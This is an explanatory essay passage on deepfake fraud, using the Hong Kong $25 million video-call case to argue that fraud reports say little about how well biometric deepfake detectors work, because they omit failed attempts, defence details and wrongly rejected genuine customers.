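In the best-known case of deepfake fraud, which became public in early 2024, an employee of a company in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with deepfaked colleagues. The fakes had to convince a person rather than a biometric system, and as far as public accounts show, the employee had no automatic detector to consult. A specialist at iBeta, the test laboratory in the sponsored Biometric Update article, says organisations began to take injection attacks seriously with this case. The case helps explain the demand for testing, but it is weak evidence of what testing would achieve.

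Even a case in which a fake got past a bank's face check would not show how often such attacks succeed. Twenty successful frauds at one bank in a year would mean its defences failed half the time if attackers made 40 attempts, but one time in a thousand if they made 20,000. Court records and news stories begin with a victim or a loss, so they rarely include failed attempts or successful frauds that nobody noticed.

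Case reports also tend not to describe the defence. To learn anything about a training method from them, a reader would need to know whether a detector was running, which version it was, what threshold the operator had set and whether the fake entered through the camera or bypassed it. A bank has good reasons to keep these details private. Someone would also need to have kept the sample and analysed it to tell whether the attacker added an adversarial change or just used a good deepfake, because the outcome could be the same.

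Operators could count the attempts their detectors block, but these counts include genuine customers who were wrongly rejected, for example because of poor lighting. When attacks are rare, such customers may account for most of the thousands of blocked deepfakes a company reports.
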